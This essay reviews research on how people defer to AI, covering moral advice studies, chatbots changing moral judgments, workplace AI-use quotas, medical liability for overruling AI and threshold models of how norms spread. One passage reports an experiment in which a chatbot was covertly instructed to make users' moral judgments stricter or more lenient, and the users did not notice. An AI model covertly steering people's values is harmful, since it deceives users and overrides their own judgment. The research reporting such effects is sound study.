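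*User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a small study in which people moved from recommendation feeds to a chatbot. Some were used to features such as YouTube Music's shuffle, which plays songs similar to ones they had enjoyed. The researchers had participants write instructions for ChatGPT, including how it should explain its choices, and then ask it for music at least once a day. Unlike shuffle, this required participants to put into words what they wanted. Asking a chatbot can therefore involve more thought about one's own taste than accepting a feed does, at least for someone who writes more than "recommend me a song".

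Chatbots can also help people search without recommending anything, as when someone asks only which bands are playing on Saturday. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), a study of how people look for live events, distinguishes AI that advises from AI that helps users explore what is available.

An AI agent that chooses for someone goes further than a feed or an adviser. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), researchers told a language model to choose one item from a list, in some versions after it had read a description of the person or their earlier choices. They found that using such agents made people's choices less distinctive and less diverse. This finding gives some support to the suspicion, which Longoni and Cian's participants seem to have had, that machines overlook what is unusual about a person. The effect would also make deference on taste hard to see, because friends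 who like the same restaurants as a result of using similar software may assume that they have similar tastes.

### How people rate AI's moral advice

People who don't know the source often rate AI's moral reasoning above that of humans. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), a representative sample of 299 American adults compared explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong, and rated GPT-4's above those written by humans. The human explanations came from university students, so they were a fairly easy standard to beat. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to the model's writing style.

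Later researchers compared GPT-4o with a stronger rival, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The study used 900 raters and 50 dilemmas, and nuance was the only measure without a significant difference, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

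Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed part of the objection about style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. In a pilot, people who did not know who wrote each answer chose GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time. A small panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, though with so few experts this preference could easily be chance. The result gives no sign that experts judged GPT-4's advice more harshly than other people did.

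The main experiment tested the effect of knowing the source. Each of 642 participants read five dilemmas from the column and chose between a human expert and an AI.

| What participants saw | Chose the AI | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, labelled | 46.8% | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, unlabelled | 53.7% | 46.3% |

The groups behind the 27% and 47% figures answered different questions. The first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, and the other two said which piece of advice was more useful. Someone could prefer to hear from a person and still think the AI wrote the better answer, so the jump doesn't necessarily show that people lose their aversion once they see how good the advice is, as Meincke and colleagues interpret it. The last two rows are a fair comparison, and they show that labelling the advice lowered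 the share of people who favoured the AI's by about seven percentage points.

In four dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after seeing its advice. These dilemmas were among the less emotional ones, such as whether it is acceptable to move unattended beach gear. Appiah had given clear instructions in them, while GPT-4 was more abstract. Four cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with other findings that people who ask about right and wrong usually want a verdict.

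### Whether the advice changes their minds

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers then showed these answers to Americans who had to judge a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or pushes a stranger into its path.

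Participants judged the sacrifice more or less acceptable depending on which answer they had read. The effect was almost the same whether the answer was attributed to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor", although it may have been a little weaker for ChatGPT when the sacrifice meant pushing the stranger. The analysis included only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified both the advisor and the advice, so it may overstate the effect on people who read less carefully.

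Few participants noticed the influence. 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but the judgments they said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read.

A later experiment by the same group, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), tested whether ChatGPT's advice is more persuasive when it comes with an argument. Participants judged a dilemma about sacrificing a life. Some saw only a recommendation, and others also saw a short argument for it. The argument did not make the advice more persuasive.

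Landes and colleagues studied everyday conflicts between self-interest and duty because few people ever face a trolley problem. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. In their first study, 189 British adults read advice written by GPT-4o and attributed either to ChatGPT or to a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers than people who read generous advice, by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but advice attributed to him was no more persuasive.

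In the second study, 490 people asked a chatbot for help with other problems before it gave them moral advice. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless help with those problems. For example, it suggested daily interpretive dance to one person whose teammates were not doing their share of a project. The people who got useless help thought poorly of the chatbot, but its moral advice changed their answers about as much as it changed everyone else's.

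The third study, with 663 people, tested whether the chatbot's reasons mattered. The chatbot always recommended the selfish option, but it gave sensible reasons, no reasons (a neutral summary of the situation) or absurd ones, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. With no reasons, the recommendation moved people about seven points towards the selfish option, and sensible reasons were no more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people about seven points towards the generous option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough".

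That is a reasonable interpretation, but the sensible reasons may have added little to what participants already knew, since anyone can see why $300 is better than $200. The neutral summary also ended by mentioning the higher offer, which may itself have worked as a reason.

Reasons did matter in a Russian experiment modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which actors agree on a wrong answer to see whether a participant will go along with them. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, divided 165 people into a control group and three others. Before answering moral dilemmas, people in these three groups heard answers that went against common moral opinion. One group heard them from four actors on a video call, another from a supposed AI, and the third from a supposed AI that justified each answer in a sentence or two. The AI was a set of recordings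 in a robotic voice. Its influence was comparable to the actors' when it justified its answers and weaker when it didn't. A bare recommendation may be enough when the choice is between two ordinary options, while an answer that most people find wrong needs some defence. The paper's account of how it scored conformity is confusing, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A chatbot's influence on moral judgments can last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to make their judgments stricter or more lenient. Their judgments moved in the intended direction and had moved further two weeks later, while conversations with an ordinary chatbot had no such effect. The participants didn't realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found it no more convincing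 than the ordinary one. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) also reports substantial changes in moral judgment after people read a model's counterarguments, but it had no comparison group that read counterarguments written by a human. Both experiments tested deliberate persuasion, so they are better evidence of how chatbots could influence users than of how they normally do.

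### Who should make the decision

People are less accepting of AI when it would make moral rules than when it would enforce them. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) asked 302 Americans to imagine a clothing company that wants to avoid forced labour. Some read that the company had adopted outside rules and needed someone to enforce them. Others read that it needed someone to decide the rules. Participants then rated whether an AI or a human would lead to more ethical results, on a scale where 100 meant the AI. The average rating was 47 for enforcing rules and 34 for making them.

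When the job was to decide, 52% said that moral questions need a human because they are emotional, subjective or complex, compared with 33% when the job was to enforce. The AI's lack of selfish motives came up in 35% of explanations about enforcing and 18% of those about deciding. In earlier experiments by the same team, people who read about only one kind of enforcer thought better of a company that used an AI than of one that used a human. But when people compared the two directly, they still slightly preferred the human on average, even for enforcement.

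Interviews have produced similar findings. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers asked people how to decide which patient should receive a donated kidney. Many hoped that AI could correct human errors, but most wanted a human to make the final decision. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants advised by a robot often questioned its moral authority even when they agreed with its advice. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Nobody described following the robot blindly, and those who took its advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

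Some of this distrust may come from the kind of morality people expect from a machine. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) found that people expect AI advisers to judge actions by their overall consequences, such as by favoring the sacrifice of one person to save five, and that they distrust advisers who reason this way. Everett said in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* that trust depends on both an AI's accuracy and whether people are comfortable with its moral reasoning. People might therefore be less resistant to a chatbot that talked about promises and loyalty.

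### How all three can be true

People can rate an AI's moral reasoning highly, change their minds because of it and still refuse to let it decide. In a blind rating, people judge a piece of writing, and they can admire it without wanting its author to make decisions for others. Letting an AI allocate kidneys gives it power over other people, who may want someone to blame if an allocation goes wrong. Reading its advice seems to give it no power, because the reader still makes the final judgment and feels that it is her own.

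That feeling is unreliable, as the 80% in Krügel's experiment show. Refusing to let AI make moral decisions therefore does little to prevent AI from influencing them. For example, a hospital committee could insist that only humans allocate kidneys while each member privately asks a chatbot which patient deserves one.

These findings may not show deference to AI in particular. In experiments that compared ChatGPT with a human adviser, both changed people's judgments by about the same amount, so participants may have been responding to a recommendation regardless of who made it. The dilemmas were also imaginary or belonged to strangers, so the results may not apply to someone deciding whether to break a promise to her own uncle, whom she knows and will have to face afterwards.

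Krügel and colleagues also found that 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but only 67% thought the other participants would have. People may therefore believe that others defer to AI on moral questions more than they do themselves. The second test for a norm is whether people hold this sort of belief.

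## Are workers now expected to consult AI?

Some employers now require staff to use AI, and several consider AI use in performance reviews or promotions. Few of these rules require anyone to agree with its output. Professionals such as doctors face added pressure, because jurors may judge a mistake more harshly if the doctor overruled an AI that was right.

### What employers have put in writing

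Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, called using AI "a baseline expectation" in a memo to staff dated 20 March 2025. He made the memo public in early April because, he said, someone was leaking it. According to BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can’t do the job*, teams would have to show that AI could not help them before asking for more staff or resources. Nolan (2025), in Fortune, took this to mean that Shopify would hire no one unless staff could prove that AI couldn't do the work.

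In a passage of the memo that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Lütke told staff they were "welcome to try" to opt out of learning to use AI, but that he could not see this working. Lütke also planned to add questions about AI use to Shopify's performance and peer reviews. The peer reviews are especially relevant to norms because colleagues, as well as managers, would judge how a person uses AI.

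On 28 April 2025, Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, followed with his own memo. In the part that Willison (2025) reproduced, he said AI use would count in hiring and performance reviews, and teams would get new positions only if they could not automate more of their work. Munis (2026) reported in *‘I’m not going to force you’* that he withdrew the rule on reviews a year later. Employees had asked whether he wanted them to use "AI for AI's sake", according to Entrepreneur's *Duolingo’s CEO Sparked Backlash Over Performance Reviews*. Von Ahn still thought AI would often help, but said Duolingo should judge people on doing their jobs as well as possible.

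Other companies went further in 2026. The consulting firm Accenture told associate directors and senior managers that they must use its AI tools regularly to be considered for top promotions, and began tracking some senior employees' weekly log-ins. The policy excludes staff in 12 European countries, according to HRD's *Accenture ties AI use to leadership promotions*. Fortune (2026), drawing on a Financial Times report, reported that KPMG and the doorbell maker Ring also tie pay or advancement to AI use.

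Some of the strictest rules come from China. *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes an internet company in Shenzhen that wants AI to generate more than 80% of its programmers' code and marks down those who fall short. The head of the AI model team at the electronics company Xiaomi said publicly that team members who have fewer than 100 conversations with AI a day can resign.

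By the second half of 2026, some employers were reconsidering what to reward. *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (Irish Times, 2026) attributes this to rising costs, since companies often pay for AI tools by usage. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, December 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI but gives no credit for saving time.

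### How many workers this affects

According to Gallup's survey summary *Artificial Intelligence*, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026, but only 32% used it at least a few times a week and 16% used it daily. The share using it at least a few times a year was 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Daily use is 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks.

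Gallup's figures do not measure how many workers have managers who expect them to use AI, or how many work under a mandate. The closest figure is from May 2026, when 36% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that their manager supports their team's use of it. About half of all employees work in such organisations, so this is roughly one in six employees overall. But a manager can support AI without expecting the team to use it, and head office can impose a quota that the manager does not support. The company memos are therefore proof that mandates exist, but not that they are common.

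Gallup found that in organisations that had adopted AI, 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supports AI used it frequently, compared with 44% of other employees. Managers may be encouraging employees to use AI, but they may also be more supportive in jobs where it is more useful.

Gallup found in February 2026 that where employers provide AI tools, 67% of leaders use them frequently, compared with 46% of employees who manage nobody. Gallup attributes part of this gap to leaders doing more writing and planning. An executive who finds AI useful for drafting a strategy could easily overestimate how much it would help a technician. In a 2025 survey that Huxiu cites, 75% of company leaders thought their firm's use of AI over the past year had been a success, but only 45% of employees agreed.

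### What happened under a quota

The best evidence on how workers respond to a mandate comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large medical-device company in China. In March 2025, the company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who fell short received a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they fell short again.

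Another 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time in April and 9.1% in May. The order probably caused most of this increase, but the whole company received it at once, so there was no comparison group. These figures imply that about 45% of employees had still not tried the assistant two months after it became compulsory.

Many of those who did use it were filling a quota. Among employees with any use, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity surged towards the end of each month. Gong and colleagues, who could read every query, found that 31% either repeated one the same employee had already sent that month or had nothing to do with work.

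In July, headquarters lowered the target to 100 because employees found 200 too time-consuming. Some branches announced the change at once, while others waited for months or kept the old target for the rest of the year. This let Gong and colleagues compare employees under different targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by an average of 29 queries a month, or 30%. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, while the number of useful queries barely changed. Sales employees' monthly sales rose by 7%, perhaps because they spent less time inventing questions.

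Most of this looks like compliance with a rule. Employees' query counts clustered around 200 until their branch announced the lower target, then around 100. Someone following a social norm would have responded to what her colleagues did and expected of her, not to the exact number in a human resources notice. The useful queries that remained could reflect a habit, a norm or the reduced quota, and the company would have had to abolish the quota to find out which.

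Mandates can also lead people to exaggerate how much they use AI. Huxiu describes employees who present plans they wrote themselves as AI-generated because their managers would not otherwise approve them. At Meta, staff set up a ranking of who used the most tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure use. The ranking came down after two days, but the company kept counting tokens. Mandates could thus lead to pluralistic ignorance, because workers who see inflated totals may conclude that their colleagues rely on AI far more than they do.

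### Using AI without accepting its answer

Log-ins, queries and tokens measure how much people use AI, not whether they follow its recommendations. A Shopify engineer who asks an AI for three designs, rejects them all and draws her own has still used AI, and she might do well in a review of how effectively she uses it.

Quotas for output come closer to requiring acceptance. If AI must write 80% of a programmer's code, he has to keep much of what it produces, though he may still judge it carefully. Huxiu describes an entertainment company that expected AI to generate more than 40% of its designers' images each month. The designers rejected most of what the AI produced, often generating an image dozens of times to get one they could use.

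Workers also sometimes accept AI output without trusting it. One worker in the same article deliberately left the AI's mistakes uncorrected because he feared the company would fire him once the AI had learned to do his job. His work might look as if he had deferred to the AI, although he knew its output was wrong.

A mandate could still encourage deference indirectly, by leading managers to expect more work. The designers' workload doubled after their company introduced its quota. People with more to produce have less time to check each item, and many employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey already admitted to skipping that check.

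### How ignoring AI could become negligent

For doctors, lawyers and other professionals, the expectation to consult AI may come from negligence law rather than an employer. Suppose a radiologist reads a scan without AI and misses a tumour. She owes the patient a duty of care either way, so the dispute would be about whether she met the standard of a reasonable professional. Under the Bolam test, English courts consider whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support what she did. Under a later case, Bolitho, that opinion must also withstand logical analysis.

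As long as few radiologists use AI, a radiologist sued for missing a tumour without it can easily find experts who would have read the scan as she did. That becomes harder once most of her colleagues use a tool that reliably finds tumours they would miss. If no expert can give a good reason for not using the tool, a court could find her negligent. The patient would still have to prove that using it would probably have prevented the harm.

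The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, used a similar example in its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms in July 2026. The law firm Clyde & Co expects the Bolam test to remain central, according to its commentary *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). That would protect a radiologist who works without AI as long as responsible colleagues can defend the choice. The taskforce also gave the example of a solicitor who fails to tell a client that AI could help review a large volume of documents, as Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports. The taskforce's statement is not law, but the taskforce says English judges have directly adopted earlier ones.

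Some lawyers doubt that such claims will often succeed. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* suggests that where several tools would be adequate, professionals should be left to choose between them. The law firm reads the radiologist example as implying that liability is likely only where the tool could make a major difference to the outcome, but it acknowledges that some of the taskforce's other examples involve smaller differences.

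An American Medical Association survey found that 81% of US physicians used AI professionally in 2026, up from 38% in 2023 (Pennic 2026, *AMA Survey*). The survey counts doctors who use AI only for paperwork, so it does not show that AI is the standard of care for reading scans. A commentary in Physicians Practice (2026) argues that AI raises the minimum that patients can expect, so care that was acceptable five years ago may no longer satisfy a jury. The health-law scholar David Simon told Medical Economics (2025) that AI will probably change the standard of care, but gradually and "in certain subspecialties".

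### What mock jurors thought of overruling an AI

A radiologist who consults an AI and overrules it takes a different risk: if she is wrong, the patient's lawyer can point out that she saw a correct warning. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how much this matters. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest.

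The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. The others varied whether an AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes. The table shows results for four versions of the brain-bleed case.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
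| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but participants blamed her much more when the AI had been right. Bernstein suggests that many people think of AI as "magic" and expect it to get everything right. Hindsight could also explain part of the result. Participants knew the patient had been bleeding, so they may have blamed the radiologist for dismissing a correct warning, whatever its source. The experiment had no version in which a human colleague gave the warning.

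It also tested only missed abnormalities. Following a false alarm may put a patient through needless scans, but this will usually do less harm than missing a bleed, so a radiologist has a reason to report whatever the AI flags, even if she sees nothing. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients then bear the anxiety and expense of follow-up tests. A radiologist who reports a bleed only to avoid a lawsuit isn't deferring to the AI, because she doesn't believe it, but its judgment still decides what happens to the patient.

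The team's follow-up, published in March 2026, suggests a way to reduce the risk. All 282 participants read that an AI had found a brain bleed and the radiologist had not. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care when she had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when she had looked both before and after. Jurors may therefore be more forgiving of someone who forms her own opinion and then reconsiders it. The experiment can't separate the benefit of looking first from that of looking twice.

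Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested treatment instead of diagnosis. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor gave her either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. A hospital AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. These are the averages for 1,202 American adults, arranged by the dose the patient received:

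| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended this dose | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Americans rated the doctor about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended the dose given, whether or not that dose was standard. This was slightly more than the 0.3 points doctors gained by giving the standard dose. The pattern was weaker in Germany. The AI's support made a clear difference to the ratings of 248 German physicians only when the dose was nonstandard, and to those of the German public only when it was standard. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, while American courts usually leave the decision to a jury.

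Even the lowest American average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not generally regard overruling the AI as unreasonable. The data are from 2023 and 2024, but *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reported similar results from an earlier American experiment with the same story. The advantage of having an AI's support therefore predates ChatGPT.

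### Penalties for not checking

Courts have also punished people for trusting AI too much. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had used the chatbot for research without checking that the decisions existed. The judge wrote that using a reliable AI tool for assistance was not inherently improper. He penalised the lawyers for submitting invented decisions and for standing by them after the court questioned whether they were real.

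The taskforce's statement makes the same distinction for English law. It says a professional could be negligent for not using AI, depending on the profession and the task, but is "likely" to be negligent for not overseeing an AI system's output. Clyde & Co advises clinicians to record what they asked a chatbot, how they applied its answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. A clinician who can't explain why she agreed may have deferred to the chatbot without noticing.

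Professional bodies are also trying to ensure that people make the decisions. In June 2026, the AMA adopted policies to keep AI under physicians' oversight, and its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). New Law Journal reports that in England, the Civil Justice Council has consulted on whether lawyers should have to declare their use of AI in court documents. A declaration would remind lawyers that they are responsible for what they sign, while still allowing them to use AI.

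These rules are clear about who is responsible, but they can't remove the incentive found in the juror experiments. A doctor must use her own judgment, yet she may face greater liability for a mistake if that judgment differed from the AI's.

### Norm or compliance?

A practice has to be common before it can be a norm, and consulting AI is common in some workplaces but not in most. Nearly half of technology employees use AI daily, but across all industries about two-thirds of employees use it less than a few times a week.

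There is less evidence on what workers believe about one another. Rankings and peer reviews make AI use more visible, but Gallup's figures cover people's own use, not how much they think their colleagues use it. It is also unclear whether workers approve of using AI. Executives have said plainly that people should use it, but Duolingo's staff questioned this openly enough to change the policy. Workers may also think less of colleagues who use AI.

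The evidence is strongest for the fourth test, that people who don't conform face criticism or have to explain themselves. Accenture's senior managers can miss a promotion for not using AI, and Huxiu describes bosses who patrol the office and tell off anyone without an AI tool open. But nearly all of this pressure comes from employers, so it is better evidence of compliance than of a norm among workers.

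The evidence that workers are expected to follow AI is much weaker than the evidence that they are expected to consult it. Employers rarely ask workers to follow AI, and courts and professional bodies punish people who do so without checking. The main evidence for such a norm is that mock jurors blamed doctors more for overruling an AI, but they were judging invented cases in which the patient had already been harmed.

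A mandate to use AI could still become a norm of consulting it if workers began to expect this of each other, which Shopify's peer reviews might encourage. Duolingo would be a good place to look for such a norm because it no longer evaluates AI use in performance reviews. The expectation would have outlasted the rule if employees there still felt they had to justify doing a task without AI, and would ask a colleague to justify it too.

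## How could consulting AI turn from a habit into an expectation?

People could come to expect each other to consult AI even if no employer demanded it. They might see others do it and conclude that it is sensible. They might then conclude that people approve of it, and finally that anyone who doesn't do it needs an excuse. Experiments support the early steps better than the last one. Much of the growth in AI use may have happened without these steps, just because chatbots are useful.

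### From seeing to expecting

Suppose the nurse with the distant job offer has never asked a chatbot about anything personal. Over a few months, one colleague mentions asking ChatGPT about a mortgage, another about how to settle a row over the rota, and a third about which school to choose. The nurse now believes that people around her consult AI, which is a descriptive norm. She may also conclude that doing so is sensible, since she doesn't think her colleagues would keep doing something useless.

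A worker who sees her colleagues consult AI might infer an injunctive norm, meaning that they approve of doing so. Their use alone doesn't prove approval, because people do many things they disapprove of, such as looking at their phones during dinner. But people tend to keep quiet about what embarrasses them, so colleagues who talk openly about asking a chatbot probably see nothing wrong with it.

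The last step is for the nurse to believe that they would think less of her if she took the job without asking a chatbot. That is a much bigger step, because people approve of many things they don't require, such as running marathons. It could be easier because asking takes little time or money. Someone who skips a two-minute conversation with a chatbot and then makes a mistake looks more careless than someone who didn't pay for a lawyer. Search engines are a precedent, since people sometimes tell a friend who asks an easy question to google it. Only after this step would the nurse have both of the expectations that Bicchieri requires for a social norm.

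*Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (2024), a study of an undergraduate programming course, provides some evidence on the early steps of this shift. It found that students became more comfortable using language models as they saw more of their classmates use them. One student had at first been "really scared to use it", even with permission, for fear of overusing it and getting caught.

*What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) suggests that other people influence students more by shaping their opinions of chatbots than by putting pressure on them. What students believed others thought of AI use was more closely related to how much they trusted and enjoyed chatbots than to whether they intended to use them. If students had felt obliged to use chatbots, the link with their intentions should have been stronger. But this is a correlation, and students who like chatbots may assume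 that everyone else does too.

All of this concerns consulting AI rather than deferring to it. A colleague who says "I asked ChatGPT" reveals that she consulted it, but not whether she followed its advice. For deference to spread in the same way, people would have to say things like "it told me to take the job, so I did", or listeners would have to assume that anyone who consults AI also follows its advice.

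### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how behaviour can spread through a group. Each person has an adoption threshold, the share of others they must see doing something before they do it too. Granovetter defined it as the point where the benefits of joining in outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

In his best-known example, 100 people have thresholds ranging from 0 others to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 acts alone. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, the two of them are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 act. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but the other 99 never would, because nobody would be willing to go second.

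The two groups are almost identical, yet everyone acts in one and only one person acts in the other. Similarly, two hospital wards could have nearly the same staff and opinions of AI but differ greatly in how many people consult it. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to what people privately want.

Real groups are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such differences between groups, and so more predictable. If one of the 99 people tries a chatbot on a whim, the chain can start again. This is likely to happen often, because many chatbots are free and take only a minute to try.

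### A worked example

Thresholds depend on what people can see, and much AI use is private. The following example illustrates why this matters. Its numbers are invented.

Each person would gain a benefit b from consulting AI before a big decision, and b is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the group. Consulting also carries a stigma, s, which is the disapproval people expect for doing it. It starts at 0.8 and falls as people see others consulting. If x is the share of people who consult, and v is the fraction of that use which others can see, a person consults if

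b > s(1 − vx)

Because benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of people whose benefit exceeds any given level is 1 minus that level. The share who consult therefore settles where x = 1 − s(1 − vx), which gives

x = (1 − s) ÷ (1 − sv)

At first nobody sees anyone consulting AI, so only the 20% of people whose benefit is above 0.8 consult it. If all use is visible (v = 1), the stigma falls to 0.64, which brings in another 16%, and the share keeps growing until everyone consults. If only half of use is visible (v = 0.5), people see only 10% consulting, so the stigma falls only to 0.72, and the share who consult stops growing at one third.

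Now suppose that abstaining also carries a penalty, because people who see others consulting AI start to ask why someone didn't. Let this penalty be 0.4 times the share of people seen consulting, vx. A person then consults if b > s(1 − vx) − 0.4vx. When half of all use is visible, the share of people who consult settles at one half.

| Round | All use visible | Half visible | Half visible, and abstaining has a cost |
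|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 32% |
| 3 | 49% | 31% | 39% |
| 4 | 59% | 32% | 44% |
| Eventually | 100% | 33% | 50% |

If all use is visible, a nurse whose benefit from consulting a chatbot is 0.6 starts consulting once 25% of people do. If half of use is hidden, her threshold doubles to 50%, and she never consults because the share of people consulting stops at 33%. If abstaining also carries a penalty, her threshold falls to 33% and she eventually consults, although the chatbot is no more useful to her than before.

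Even a little privacy makes a large difference. If people can see 90% of use instead of all of it, the share settles at 71% instead of 100%.

### Tipping points

In the example, the share who consult climbs steadily from 20%. With other numbers, it can stay at zero until something pushes it past a tipping point. Suppose all use is visible, the stigma of consulting starts at 1.1, and the penalty for abstaining is still 0.4 times the visible share. Nobody's benefit is as high as 1.1, so nobody starts. If a temporary push, such as a free trial, raises the share above 20%, it keeps rising until everyone consults. After a smaller push, the share drops back to zero.

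According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling looked for all the levels at which a group could settle, while Granovetter asked which level it would reach starting from zero. Both approaches are useful here because this group could settle at zero or at 100%, but would never get from zero to 100% without help.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested whether a determined minority can provide that help. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of members saw a picture of a face, and each member typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added people told to use a different name, whatever anyone else did.

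In the five groups where this committed minority made up less than 25%, it failed. The largest such minority was 21%, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where the minority made up between 25% and 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other members had adopted the new name by the end. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had just one more committed member than the group that didn't.

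About a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day, but the experiment by Centola and colleagues does not show that the United States is at a tipping point. They stress that 25% is not a universal value and that their participants had strong incentives to match one another. A name for a face is useful only if other people use it too, while a chatbot can help someone whose friends have never heard of it. Most people who use chatbots are also not trying to persuade others to use them. The result may apply better to a team that has to choose a shared way of working, such as running every client proposal past an AI before a meeting.

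A group can keep a norm even when nearly all its members would prefer another. In VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the economists Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler describe an experiment with 54 groups of 20 people. Members paid a penalty if they chose differently from most of their group. Everyone preferred the same option at first, but their preferences gradually shifted until nearly all would have been better off with another one. In six of the groups, members gained from switching only if at least 43% of them switched. No more than 20% ever did, so all six groups kept the original option.

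The researchers then tried to get other groups out of this trap. When they made switching more rewarding or lowered the penalty for deviating, 11 of 12 groups switched. When they kept the 43% threshold but told members what the others preferred or let them vote in a poll, 10 of 12 switched.

These results suggest that a norm of consulting AI could outlast people's enthusiasm for it, and that a norm of deciding without AI could survive for a while after most people had privately come to prefer consulting it. In both cases, people would find it easier to change if they knew what others wanted.

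### Does it matter that others use AI?

A few experiments have directly tested whether people respond differently to AI when they think its use is common. In one of the earliest, reported in *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018), people solved mazes against the clock and could pay for help from an imperfect algorithm. Telling people how many others had used the algorithm affected whether they adopted it more than telling them how accurate it was.

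Participants who adopted the algorithm after learning about others' use of it were more attentive and performed better than those who adopted it without any information about it. People can therefore copy others' decision to use AI and still check what it does.

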